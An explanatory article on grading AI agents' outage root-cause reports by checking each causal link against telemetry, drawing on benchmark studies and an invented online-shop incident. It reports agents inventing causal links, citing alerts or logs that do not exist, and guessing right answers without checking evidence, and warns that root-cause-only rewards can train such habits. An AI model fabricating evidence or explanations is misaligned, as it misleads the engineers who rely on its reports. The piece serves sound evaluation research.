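# Grading AI root-cause reports by checking each causal link against logs, metrics and traces

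## Root-cause reports, telemetry and the grading problem

Root-cause analysis means tracing a failure back to the fault that started it. In software, on-call engineers do this during and after an outage, and AI agents now do part of the work. A language model queries the system's records, runs its own analysis code and writes a report that names the fault and explains how it led to the failure. A grader who knows the true fault can easily check whether the report names it, but the explanation is harder to check and can be false even when the named fault is right.

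The human version of such a report is the postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines it as a written record of an incident that covers its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Google's teams pass the draft to senior engineers, who ask among other things whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep". Prevention is one of the main purposes, and a team that misunderstands how a fault spread is likely to repair the wrong thing.

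In published tests, agents mostly investigate microservice applications, which consist of many small services that each run in their own process and call one another over a network. A shop might have one service for its catalogue and another for checkout. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of language models on this task, describes a root cause by the component where the failure began, the time it began and the reason, such as an overloaded processor. It also notes that a failure spreads to components that depend on the broken one or share a machine with it. The symptom, the visible failure that raised the alarm, may therefore appear several services away from the root cause. A causal link is one claimed step between the two, of the form "this event brought about that event". The links from root cause to symptom make up the propagation path, which can be a plain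 chain or a branching graph.

Nolan (2022), in *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22*, describes a real path of this kind. Slack keeps frequently used data in a cache, a fast in-memory store that reduces repeated database queries. During a routine upgrade, a helper program restarted on one machine after another. Each time it restarted on a cache machine, control software swapped in an empty replacement. The application then sent the reads that the cache could no longer answer to the database, through a query that had to touch every partition of the data. The database slowed until most of those queries timed out, so the cache could not refill.

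Two rounds of the same upgrade had passed without incident the week before, but this one coincided with the day's peak traffic. Engineers paused the restarts early, before anyone suspected them, but by then pausing made no difference. Service came back after they limited new sessions and changed the query. Giving "The upgrade restarted the cache machines" as the root cause would have been correct but of little help to the team in deciding what to fix.

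### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers and agents reconstruct a path from telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from a widely used open-source project for collecting such data, divides it into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message from a service. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace follows one request through the services it touches, and each timed step in it is a span. One line of each, invented for a shop whose checkout is failing, might look like this:

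```
log     14:03:41.212  ERROR checkout: no database connection after 5000 ms
metric  14:03:30      db_pool_in_use{pool="shop-db"} = 50
span    14:03:36.210  trace=7f3a  checkout/acquire-connection  5002 ms  error
```

Each kind of telemetry has blind spots. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, note that similar metric curves can have different causes, that a container (the isolated package in which a service runs) may stall before it writes its error to the log, and that problems inside a Java program's runtime do not appear in the spans between services. In their set of 400 labelled failures from a demonstration shop, 62.5% required at least two kinds of telemetry and 31% required all three. Kubernetes, the software that schedules and restarts containers in these systems, also produces event records,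 which Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count as a fourth kind in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. A grader can search these records much as it searches logs.

A grader cannot reread all the telemetry for every report. OpenRCA's 335 failures come with over 68 GB of it, and a single case in the collection by Bi and colleagues holds between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows. The grader therefore needs citations to find the relevant data. A citation is a pointer from a causal link to telemetry that anyone can look up again, such as a log line, a span, or a query with its time window.

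Some agents already write reports with citations. In one case from Bi and colleagues, a model reported that the inventory service had refused requests from the shopping-cart service, and cited a numbered log item that lets a reader check the claim in a few seconds. In that item, the refusal message appears 43 times in the period before the incident and 609 times during it, while the message for a successful stock lookup drops from 3,205 occurrences to none.

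### An invented incident and a false account of it

Grading an explanation of an outage requires knowing what really happened, but production outages seldom have a confirmed cause. In fault injection, an experimenter deliberately causes a known fault in a test system, so that fault is by definition the root cause of the resulting incident. Chaos engineering uses the same technique to learn how well a system copes with disturbances. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes the procedure as an experiment with a measurable steady state, an introduced event such as a server crash, and a comparison against a control group.

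The incident below is invented, but its parts are ordinary. At 14:02:00 an experimenter injects memory stress into the cache of an online shop. Chaos Mesh's *Simulate Stress Scenarios*, a manual page for a common injection tool, describes the method. A short configuration file names the target container, the amount of memory to occupy and the duration, and the tool starts a process inside the container that takes up the memory. This pushes the container over its memory limit. Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods* explains that the system terminates such a container, records the reason as "OOMKilled" (out of memory) and restarts it if possible. The shop's cache keeps nothing on disk, so it is empty after the restart.

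From there the failure travels through the database. The catalogue and checkout services share a connection pool, a fixed set of 50 open connections to that database, and this is how a problem with browsing becomes a problem with paying. The full path has five links:

| Link | Earlier event | Later event | Trace in the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory stress begins in the cache (14:02:00) | Kubernetes kills and restarts the cache (14:02:40) | "OOMKilled" record and restart time |
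| 2 | The cache restarts empty | Catalogue reads fall through to the database | Database load rises from 200 to 1,900 queries a second |
| 3 | Catalogue reads flood the database | The connection pool fills | 50 of 50 connections in use at 14:03:30 |
| 4 | The pool has no free connection | Checkout requests wait 5 seconds and time out | Checkout spans and timeout messages in the log |
| 5 | Checkout requests time out | The error alert fires (14:05) | Failed checkouts rise from 0.2% to 18% |

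The pattern resembles Slack's outage, but without the loop that kept the cache empty. It is also old. In Luu and Yue's account of cache failures at Twitter, Yue recalls a time when restarting a single cache server would, on a good day, leave the site answering about 95% of requests successfully.

Suppose an agent investigates the shop and files this report, also invented:

> Memory stress exhausted the cache, which restarted at 14:02:40. The restart caused long garbage-collection pauses in the catalogue service. These pauses slowed checkout until requests timed out, and the error alert fired at 14:05.

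Garbage collection reclaims memory a program no longer needs, and some forms of it pause the program while they run. The report identifies the correct root cause, and its first link and its last, from the timeouts to the alert, are true. The two middle links are fabricated links, which are causal links stated as fact that the telemetry contradicts or does not support. This makes the report an ungrounded diagnosis, meaning a correct root cause without a verified path to the symptom. It never mentions the database or its connection pool. An engineer who trusted it would adjust the catalogue service's memory settings and leave the shop just as vulnerable to the next cache restart.

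The story is easy to believe because such pauses do occur. In 14 of Cai and colleagues' 400 cases, the injected fault is a garbage-collection pause that stops the whole program. The mechanism is also plausible, since a service that has lost its cache must rebuild many objects in its own memory, which can make its garbage collector work harder. But this did not happen in this incident, and a grader can confirm that only by checking the telemetry.

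### What three graders can see

Researchers grade these reports mainly to compare agents and to train them. In October 2026, for example, Bi and colleagues compared agents on 90 cases. Simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model named a correct component first in 65–77% of cases, averaged over three mid-priced models. Five published agents with hand-designed procedures did so in 16–53%. A team could reasonably choose an agent based on a gap that large if the score measures what the team cares about.

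The second use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The grade is all or part of that reward. *ORACL* (2026), which applies language models to scaling microservices up and down, bases its correctness reward on whether the model identified the right faulty components and root causes. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also grades the path. A language model scores the root cause as 0 or 100, and scores the claimed propagation chain by F1, a measure that falls both when the chain omits true steps and when it adds wrong ones. The agent's past runs are ranked by these scores, and the rewards are estimated from that ranking. A grader's mistake does more harm in training than in a comparison. If the reward depends only on the root cause, training pushes the model to name the cause correctly but not to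 get the path right.

An OpenRCA-style grader compares the named component, time and reason with the recorded ones and awards one point if every requested element matches, and zero otherwise. In the invented report about the shop, it finds "cache" and "memory stress", so it gives the false account full marks, as it would the true one. The scorer used by Bi and colleagues works on the same principle, so the checkable citation about the inventory service had no effect on that agent's score. Such graders are useful because they cost little to run and give the same answer every time, but they also reward lucky or well-informed guesses. Bi and colleagues cite audits in which simple rules, or prior expectations that used no telemetry, scored highly on some public benchmarks.

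*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gives an example of the problem from a related setting, the diagnosis of faults in data pipelines. A dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million because a table several steps upstream serves the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table. One had opened the exchange rates and the payments and followed the dependencies between them, while the other had read only the dashboard figure and a build log, and then guessed. A grader that checks only the answer cannot tell the two agents apart. Among correct answers from seven commercial models, an average of 18% lacked adequate support, judged by what the agent had looked at. However, an agent can open every relevant table and still write a false explanation, and the shop's false report could come from such an agent.

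A language-model judge is a language model that receives the whole report, not just the named cause, along with grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. A text-only judge grades from the report's wording alone. It could catch a report that contradicts itself or puts an effect before its cause. The false report has neither defect. Its times are in order, each step is technically possible, and the prose is confident. *SymDiag* (2026), which covers checking language models' reasoning in general, warns that such judges are inconsistent and may prefer fluent but logically flawed reasoning.

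A more capable model would not fully solve this, because the deciding fact is missing from the text. An experienced engineer with only the report would have the same problem. Giving the judge a written copy of the true path would expose this particular fake, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels can omit valid routes to a diagnosis, and that agents which take an unlisted route then get too little credit.

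A judge with tools can query the telemetry before it grades. For the second link of the false report, it would look up the catalogue service's garbage-collection pauses between 14:02:40 and 14:05. In the invented telemetry, the longest pause stays near 15 milliseconds before, during and after the incident, far too short to delay a checkout by five seconds. The span of a failed checkout shows that the request spent those five seconds waiting for a database connection. Both middle links fail the check, and the same queries reveal the full connection pool that the report left out.

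A judge with access to telemetry can still reach the wrong verdict. If it looked only at traces, it would find slow spans in the catalogue service, whose reads are queuing at the database, and might take them as proof of the garbage-collection pauses. Passing a false link like this is called a false acceptance, and failing a true one is a false rejection. If the catalogue service records no garbage-collection metrics, the judge may find no evidence for or against the link, which is then unsupported rather than refuted. Querying telemetry also takes more time and money than simply comparing names.

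The resulting design has three steps. First, the agent must write its account as a list of causal links, with at least one citation for each. The grader then opens every citation, confirms that the telemetry exists and matches the agent's description, and tests whether it supports the claimed step from one event to the next. Finally, the grader computes a score from the verdicts on the links and from the root cause. The agent that blamed garbage collection would have to cite evidence of the pauses. If it cites nothing, the link fails. If it cites a chart of slow catalogue responses, the grader has to notice that slow responses are not pauses. Few experiments have tested this exact combination of steps, so much of the evidence for and against it comes from related tasks, such as the data pipelines of Kwok and colleagues.

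## How often a correct root cause comes with an unproven causal path

A causal account can fail at a link in three ways. A false link is a claimed step that never happened, like the garbage-collection pauses in the invented shop. A true but untested link is a step that did happen, but the agent never looked at telemetry that could confirm it. An agent that wrote that the full connection pool made checkout wait, without opening a single checkout span or log line, would be right through luck or general experience. A missing link is a real step that the account leaves out, as the false report left out the database.

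These faults need different checks. Comparing an account with a record of the true path exposes false and missing links, but a lucky guess passes. To catch the guess, a grader has to look at what the agent queried or cited. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about root causes, arguing that a label for the faulty component is not enough to distinguish evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck". Published studies count different mixtures of the three faults, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

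### A correct service without a verified path

The most direct measurement comes from *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026), which built a benchmark of 500 incidents and tested 11 language models on it. Each incident has a reference path worked out from the known injected fault. On average, the models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. Fang and colleagues call this shortfall the ungrounded diagnosis. If both figures are shares of the same 500 cases, the shortfall is 14.5 percentage points, so about 19% of the reports with a correct service had no verified path.

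That 19% combines false links and missing links, because an agent that invents a step and an agent that skips one both fail to match the reference path. The figure probably leaves out links that are true but that the agent never tested, because the grading compares the agent's path with a verified reference path and doesn't check what the agent looked up. An agent that guessed the whole path correctly would count as grounded. The figure could also be too high, since a report may follow a real route that the reference path lacks.

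Fang and colleagues' third figure is much lower. The models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. This figure measures how completely an agent names the causes, not whether its causal path is correct. The dataset card *OpenRCA2 v1* (May 2026) describes 500 cases that appear to be the same benchmark or an early version of it, and the first case listed helps explain the low figure. In that case, from a hotel-booking application, faults start in two services at once, "geo" and "profile". An agent that names only "geo" has found a correct service but misses the exact set, as does an agent that names both and adds a third service where no fault started.

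The card also reports that the longest path in each case passes through a median of three services, with a mean of 3.46 and a maximum of nine. A path through three services has only two links. If Fang and colleagues used these cases, many of the ungrounded diagnoses failed on short paths.

Studies in neighbouring fields found similar shortfalls. Kwok and colleagues reported a figure of 18% for data pipelines. They also cite AgentLens, a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their software tests, depending on the model, had reached the correct fix through a chaotic or unverified process. Those studies examined how the agent worked, whereas OpenRCA 2.0 compares paths, so the closeness of its 19% to Kwok and colleagues' 18% is probably a coincidence.

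### Scoring the services and the links separately

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) gives partial credit for causal paths, which shows how much of a path was right, unlike a yes-or-no verdict on the whole path. The study covers 5,000 runs, with 500 incidents in each of ten set-ups. The incidents were faults injected into Train Ticket, a test application for booking railway tickets. Nine set-ups ran the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, in nine different agent frameworks, the programs that decide how a model plans its work and calls its tools. The tenth ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of those frameworks, ThinkDepth.ai.

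At the end of each run, the agent named a root-cause service and drew a graph of how the fault had spread from service to service. Lu and colleagues compared this graph with a reference graph in two ways:

```
Node F1 = 2 × |V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)
Edge F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)
```

V is the set of services in the agent's graph, and V* is the set in the reference graph. E and E* are the corresponding sets of directed links. Both measures are F1 scores, so they run from 0 to 1 and fall when the agent leaves out a correct service or link or adds a wrong one.

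The invented shop shows how much the two scores can differ. At the level of services, the fault travelled from the cache to the catalogue, the database and then checkout. In the false report, it goes from the cache to the catalogue and then straight to checkout. All three services in the report are on the true path, so Node F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. Only one of the report's two links matches, so Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.40.

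Even an edge F1 of 0.40 is too high, because the report attributes the matching link, from the cache to the catalogue, to garbage-collection pauses that never happened. Edge F1 compares only the two services and the direction, so the link still gets full credit. To check each link against telemetry, a grader needs the report to name the events at both ends as well as the services.

The table gives the results for six of the ten set-ups. The Node F1 column and the first Edge F1 column cover only runs that named a correct root cause.

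| Framework and model | Correct root cause | Node F1, correct runs | Edge F1, correct runs | Edge F1, wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| OpsAgent, Qwen | 45.8% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

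No set-up averaged more than 0.67 on Edge F1, even when it found the right root cause. Finding the affected services was easier, presumably because an agent can look for anything abnormal, but to find a link it must work out which abnormality led to which.

Root-cause accuracy is also a poor guide to path quality. mABC and OpsAgent are only about three points apart in accuracy, but OpsAgent's Edge F1 on correct runs is four times as high. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy by 10.8 points but left Edge F1 on correct runs almost unchanged. This is a single comparison between two models from early 2026, and newer models may do better, but it gives some reason to doubt that paths will improve automatically as answers do.

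An agent can get an Edge F1 of 0.67 when none, a third or half of its claimed links are false. It might give two of four true links and no false ones, two of three true links and one false one, or both links of a short path and two false ones. For an engineer, the first account is merely incomplete, while the other two are misleading. The published averages do not show which case is typical, so a grader should report the share of claimed links that are true separately from the share of true links that the agent found.

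Edge F1 also doesn't measure whether agents tested the links they drew. Lu and colleagues let agents draw links that no query had confirmed, so a true link scores the same whether or not the agent checked it.

The results of OpenRCA 2.0 and the study by Lu and colleagues agree, but they don't independently confirm each other. Seven of the eight people who wrote the Lu study also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, and 314 of the 500 cases in *OpenRCA2 v1* also come from Train Ticket.

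### Links that agents never tested

To find out why diagnoses go wrong, Lu and colleagues examined all 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that named a wrong root cause, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. Two of them independently labelled every run using a fixed list of failure types, and their labels matched exactly for 144 runs. They group the types into three families: evidence the agent never fetched, evidence it fetched but misread, and reasoning with no basis in the evidence. One run can have several failures. The last column of the table below adds how each failure affects the causal account.

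| Failure type | What the agent did | Sonnet | Qwen | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge untested | Claimed that one service affected another without examining the spans between them | 54.0% | 68.3% | Untested link, true or false |
| Baseline gap | Made no comparison with a healthy period before the incident | 26.0% | 51.9% | Normal behaviour can become a false link |
| Semantics misread | Confused the calling service's side of a request with the called service's side | 86.0% | 61.5% | False link, often with the direction reversed |
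| Silence as health | Took missing or flat data to mean that a service was well | 30.0% | 44.2% | Missing link |
| Anchor lock | Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it | 28.0% | 34.6% | False link that survives contrary evidence |

Requiring citations most directly addresses the "edge untested" failure. In the shop example, a single failed checkout span would have been enough to show that the garbage-collection explanation was wrong. However, a link labeled "edge untested" may still be correct. The label may also overstate how often agents had no evidence, because it covers only tests on spans, and an agent might have confirmed a link from logs or metrics.

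Without a baseline, an agent can make errors that look well supported. It could accurately cite the catalogue's garbage-collection pauses during the outage as evidence of memory trouble, even though the pauses were just as long before the outage. A grader that confirms only that the cited data exist would accept the citation. To catch the error, the grader also needs the same measurement from a healthy period.

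An agent can easily confuse the two sides of a request because the service that makes a call often records problems in the service it calls. For example, the catalogue in the shop records slow spans, but an agent that blames the catalogue for them mistakes an affected service for the cause. The agent's citation leads to real and relevant data, but a person or program still has to interpret that data correctly.

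Qwen more often failed to fetch evidence, while Sonnet more often misread the evidence it had. Requiring a citation for every causal link would help most with unfetched evidence. If stronger models generally fail by misreading, a grader will depend more on checking whether the cited telemetry supports the claim.

All these percentages describe runs with a wrong root cause, so they do not measure how often a correct answer includes an untested causal link. A second experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer because it includes successful runs. They applied the same labels, except one that did not transfer, to 684 runs on 57 incidents in a demonstration shop, covering six frameworks with two models each. An annotator proposed the labels with the help of software or a language model, and 95.6% of them stood after a review of 180 runs.

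At least 18% of the runs with a correct root cause asserted a causal link that the agent had not tested on spans. Lu and colleagues report that 57.3% of all 684 runs had an untested link. They do not give a separate figure for correct runs, but a minimum can be calculated from their averages. Wrong runs had 3.29 failure types on average, correct runs 0.71, and all runs together 1.94, so about 48% of the runs were wrong. Even if every wrong run had an untested link, that would account for only 48 of the 57.3 percentage points, and the rest must come from correct runs. The true share of correct runs is higher if some wrong runs had no untested links.

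The same experiment shows why rates from one setting should not be applied to another. Confusion between caller and callee appeared in only 11.8% of the 684 runs, compared with 86.0% and 61.5% of the failures on Train Ticket. The 11.8% is lower partly because it is a share of all runs, including successful ones, but the systems, frameworks and models also changed.

### Invented evidence and plausible routes

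Some agents go further than leaving a link untested and cite evidence that does not exist. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a deliberately simplified task. Instead of raw telemetry, the model received a list of extracted alerts and a map of the system, either as text or through tools. It had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a fault, a propagation path and a justification. The study ran 48,000 simulated scenarios, based on 300 injected faults in two applications, with six open-weight models of 3 to 104 billion parameters. These models were far weaker than the best available at the time.

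The researchers compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 outputs. One is fabricated evidence, in which the model cites an alert, metric, log or trace that is not in its input. Another is spurious causal attribution, a causal claim that neither the alerts nor the map supports. GPT-5, acting as judge, then labelled 3,073 of the models' reasoning records. It found fabricated evidence in 44–52% of them and spurious causal attribution in 60–84%, depending on whether the model answered in one pass, worked step by step with tools or planned first. Both rates were highest when the model answered in one pass.

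Unsupported causal claims correspond to fabricated links, since the label covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that have no evidence. The label does not count missing links. The percentages are shares of records, not of individual links. A record with three hypotheses received the label if any of them contained such a claim, and Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added a second and third hypothesis because the task required them. A record with a sound first hypothesis could therefore still count towards the 60–84%. The rates show that such claims were common, but a grader cannot use them to estimate what share of links will fail.

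The evidence that the judge labelled correctly is encouraging but limited. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 records that the judge had already labelled, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. It is unclear from the description whether 0.92 is the agreement between the two reviewers or between them and the judge. The 30 records are only about 1% of those the judge labelled, and seeing its labels first may have influenced the reviewers.

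Riddell and colleagues also scored the propagation paths, counting a path as valid if each step followed a connection on the map of the system. On the harder of the two applications, Llama 3.3, working step by step, gave at least one valid path in 73% of cases but a fully correct hypothesis, with the right location and type of fault, in 1.7%. The false report about the shop would also pass if the map connected the cache to the catalogue and the catalogue to checkout. This kind of check can reject impossible links with little work, but it cannot establish that a fault took a particular route during a particular incident.

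### Real data with the wrong meaning

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that misinterpreting real data was the most common problem when agents worked with raw telemetry. The study ran five models on all 335 incidents in the original OpenRCA benchmark, 1,675 runs in total. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Solar Pro 2 and Claude Sonnet 4, all in OpenRCA's own agent framework. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each run, and the researchers verified its classifications.

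In 71.2% of the runs, the agent gave a coherent interpretation of the data that the values did not support. This rate was above 66% for every model. The agent skipped a relevant component or measurement in 63.9% of the runs, mistook a symptom for the root cause in 39.9%, and accepted a finding without checking it against another source in 18.6%.

None of these figures is a count of links, but each reflects a different fault in the account. An agent that misinterprets data tends to assert false links. One that skips a component may leave out a link or assert one without testing it. One that mistakes a symptom for the cause omits the links that led to the symptom. The 18.6% is closest to a measure of untested claims, though it is far below the 54.0% and 68.3% that Lu and colleagues found for untested links. But Kim and colleagues asked whether the agent had verified its findings with another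 source, while Lu and colleagues asked whether it had examined the spans behind a claimed link.

The study provides little evidence about correct answers with bad explanations, because few answers were correct. Depending on the model, only 3.9–12.5% of the runs identified every requested element of the root cause. The framework may also have contributed to the high rates. One part plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code, but the planner receives only a text summary of the results. Kim and colleagues attribute the rates more to this shared framework than to the individual models.

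They also tried to correct the misinterpretations by changing the instructions, and tested two versions with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 incidents from a banking system. One version made the agent state a hypothesis for every category of measurement. The agent then looked at data it had previously ignored, but misread it about as often as before. The other version described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that better prompts will not solve the problem and suggest having a separate component verify the agent's interpretations.

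## Recording the injected fault and its true path

Before any agent sees the incident, the experimenter has to prepare a reliable record for checking the agent's interpretation of the data. For the shop, this includes writing down what the memory stress hit and when, keeping telemetry from before and during the outage, and confirming that checkouts failed. The experimenter then works out the path from the memory stress to the failed checkouts and stores everything where the agent cannot change it.

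### From a healthy system to a confirmed symptom

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that runs thousands of fault injections automatically. It produced RCABench, the collection of Train Ticket incidents that Lu and colleagues later used. (Aoyang Fang is also the first author of OpenRCA 2.0.) For each injection, the application runs for four minutes to settle. The pipeline then records four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with the fault, and redeploys the whole application before the next injection. Without the redeployment, an empty cache or a long queue left over from one fault could look like an effect of the next.

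The application needed repairs first. Several services had too little memory for their Java programs, so they slowed down unpredictably under heavier load. Such slowdowns in the healthy period would hide real changes or create false ones. Traffic should also be similar in both periods. Slack's upgrade was harmless one week and caused an outage at the next week's peak, so a quiet healthy period could make an ordinary busy hour look like part of the failure.

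For the invented shop, the record of the injection might look like this:

```
fault     memory stress, 2 GB, requested for 5 minutes
target    container "cache" in pod cache-0
started   14:02:00 UTC
ended     14:02:40 UTC, at the container restart
healthy   13:50:00 to 14:00:00 UTC
faulty    14:02:00 to 14:10:00 UTC
symptom   failed checkouts rise from 0.2% to 18%; alert at 14:05:00 UTC
```

The record should include both what the experimenter requested and what actually happened. Here the stress lasted 40 seconds instead of five minutes because the restart ended it. The outage continued long afterwards, so the recording has to run well past the end of the injection. A four-minute window would be just long enough to include the shop's alert, which came three minutes after the injection, but would miss any slower effects.

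Fang and colleagues confirm the symptom by comparing what users experience in the two periods. They detect a drop in the share of successful requests with a Z-test, which measures whether a difference between two rates is larger than chance would explain. For slow responses, they combine fixed limits, such as ten seconds, with limits based on past performance. If the shop handled 1,000 checkouts in each period, a rise in failures from 2 to 180 would be almost 14 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. A rise from 2 to 4 would be less than one standard error, and the pipeline would discard the incident.

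### What the injection record cannot prove

The record establishes the root cause, because the experimenter introduced it, but does not include the steps that followed. The same memory-stress command could make Kubernetes restart the cache, only slow the cache down, or have no effect because the operating system kills the stress process and leaves the cache running. Fang and colleagues found that this last outcome was common when they set the stress too high.

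Cai and colleagues found that pressure on the processor unexpectedly led to an out-of-memory kill. A reference path based only on the injection command would list a busy processor and slow responses, and a grader using it would reject an agent's correct report of the kill. Cai and colleagues therefore inject every fault scenario several times before they accept it, and label what an expert should be able to observe in the data. Repetition helps separate the fault's regular effects from coincidences, but it does not show how the fault led to the symptom.

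The true path is easier to record in data pipelines. Kwok and colleagues derive the reference chain mechanically from lineage, the record of which tables feed which others. Microservices have no equally complete record. A call graph lists which services call one another, but faults also travel through shared resources such as the shop's connection pool, which would not appear in a call graph as a link between the catalogue and checkout.

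### Reasoning forward with PAVE

In OpenRCA 2.0, Fang and colleagues introduced PAVE, a protocol for labelling a fault's path step by step. It starts at the known injected fault and reasons from cause to effect, which they call forward verification. An agent has to reason from effect to cause because it knows only the symptom.

In the shop, a forward check would begin with the cache at 14:02:00. Memory stress can get a container killed, so the labeller looks for a kill record and finds one. An empty cache should send more reads to the database, the extra reads could fill the connection pool, and a full pool should make checkout wait. The telemetry shows each of these effects. The labeller could also check whether the restart caused long garbage-collection pauses, but would find none and drop that branch.

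Working backward from failed checkouts is harder because many causes can produce the same symptom. A traffic surge, an inefficient query or a faulty database disk could each fill the pool. At each step the investigator must choose among possible causes, and a wrong choice misdirects the steps that follow. A labeller who already knows the cause only has to check whether each predicted effect occurred, and can therefore produce a more reliable path than an agent with the same telemetry.

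*ops-lite*, an anonymous dataset card, describes how a program can do this. The dataset appears to be a version of OpenRCA 2.0, since it has 500 cases from the same three applications and uses the same software tools. A detector first confirms that the fault is observable from end to end. A second program then starts from a registered description of the fault and lists how the fault spreads, layer by layer. The card classifies the resulting annotations as machine-generated, so their quality depends on the second program's rules.

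Forward reasoning also has a weakness, because the injection establishes only the start of the path. Every later link must still be inferred from observations. After the cache restarts, catalogue responses slow down and checkouts time out. A program that follows service calls might wrongly identify the slow catalogue as the cause of the checkout delay, when both services were waiting for the same database connections. To check, the experimenter could give checkout its own connection pool and repeat the injection. If checkout now keeps working, the failure spread through the shared pool. Doing this for every link would multiply the number of runs, so it makes most sense for links that reviewers dispute.

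In cutting 1,464 candidates to 500, *ops-lite* removed every case with a circular graph, and *OpenRCA2 v1* applied the same filter. This simplifies scoring but excludes feedback loops like the one in Slack's outage. A grader that passes every test on such a benchmark may still fail on cases with such loops.

### Labels from reviewers and from experts

RCABench originally recorded only the root cause, so Lu and colleagues added the path each fault took in their 500 incidents. They built a causal graph for each incident from the injection record, telemetry from before and after the injection, and Train Ticket's call graph. Each link represents a service call or a shared physical resource, and must be supported by abnormal spans, shifted metrics or log messages during the fault. One annotator drafted each graph, with help from an algorithm or a language model where appropriate. Two reviewers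 independently accepted or rejected it, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the graphs, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.59. The two figures differ because both reviewers accepted almost everything, one 96.8% of the graphs and the other 96.6%. Two people who approve that often will agree on most graphs even if they reject at random:

```
agreement expected by chance = 0.968 × 0.966 + 0.032 × 0.034 = 0.936
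kappa = (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) = 0.59
```

The percentages imply that both reviewers accepted 477 graphs, both rejected 10, and they disagreed about 13. Both rejected fewer than half of the 23 graphs that at least one of them rejected. The labels are probably good overall, but the reviewers were much less consistent at identifying bad ones. They also judged finished drafts, in which a missing link is easier to overlook than a wrong one. Asking a second person to draw some graphs from scratch would be a stricter test.

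Cai and colleagues labelled their two datasets, AIOps2025 and RCA100, more independently. Software detectors proposed evidence from the telemetry. Three reliability engineers then confirmed or revised the proposals without seeing one another's work, and a senior engineer resolved the remaining differences. The engineers still began with the same proposals, so all three could miss evidence that the detectors had missed.

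| | Lu and colleagues' paths | AIOps2025 | RCA100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 500 | 400 | 103 |
| First draft | One annotator, with software help | Software detectors | Software detectors |
| Human check | Two reviewers accept or reject | Three engineers revise independently | Three engineers revise independently |
| Disagreements | Senior researcher decides | Senior engineer decides | Senior engineer decides |
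| Reference | Branching graph of services | List of key evidence, no path | Chain of three or four steps with evidence for each |

AIOps2025 has 1,878 pieces of evidence, an average of 4.7 per incident, but does not arrange them into a path. A grader can use them to check whether an agent found the relevant data, but not whether it connected the events correctly. RCA100 has a causal chain for each incident, with three steps in 91 cases and four in 12. Its 661 evidence checkpoints are attached to those steps, and 99.5% of the checkpoints include a numerical condition.

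In one RCA100 incident, a fault in the payment service spreads to checkout and then to the operation that places an order. The reference requires an error count of at least 882 at each of the three steps. A program can check such a condition with a single query, but the three steps could have similar error counts without one causing the next. To confirm that payment errors caused checkout errors, a grader would want a trace with a failed payment call inside a failed checkout request. Since 98.2% of the checkpoints use metrics, a grader that relied on the checkpoints alone would seldom look for such a trace.

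The best reference for checking links would combine the two approaches in a branching graph like Lu and colleagues', with events at both ends of each link and checkpoints like those in RCA100. The five-row table for the shop has roughly this form, since each row names two events and the telemetry that records them.

### Injections that leave too little evidence

Most injections never become usable incidents. Fang and colleagues made 9,152 injections for RCABench and kept 1,430, or 15.6%. Their test detected no change in what users experienced from the rest. Nearly all the initial processor and memory stress injections failed this way, because the application coped at low settings and the operating system stopped the stress process at high settings. Many faults in Java code had no effect because the simulated users never triggered the method that contained the fault. By contrast, injections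 that aborted web requests produced a visible failure every time.

A team that plans to build its own incidents should allow for this loss and for the bias the filter introduces. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by user experience discards subtle but real degradations, so the remaining incidents are skewed towards obvious failures.

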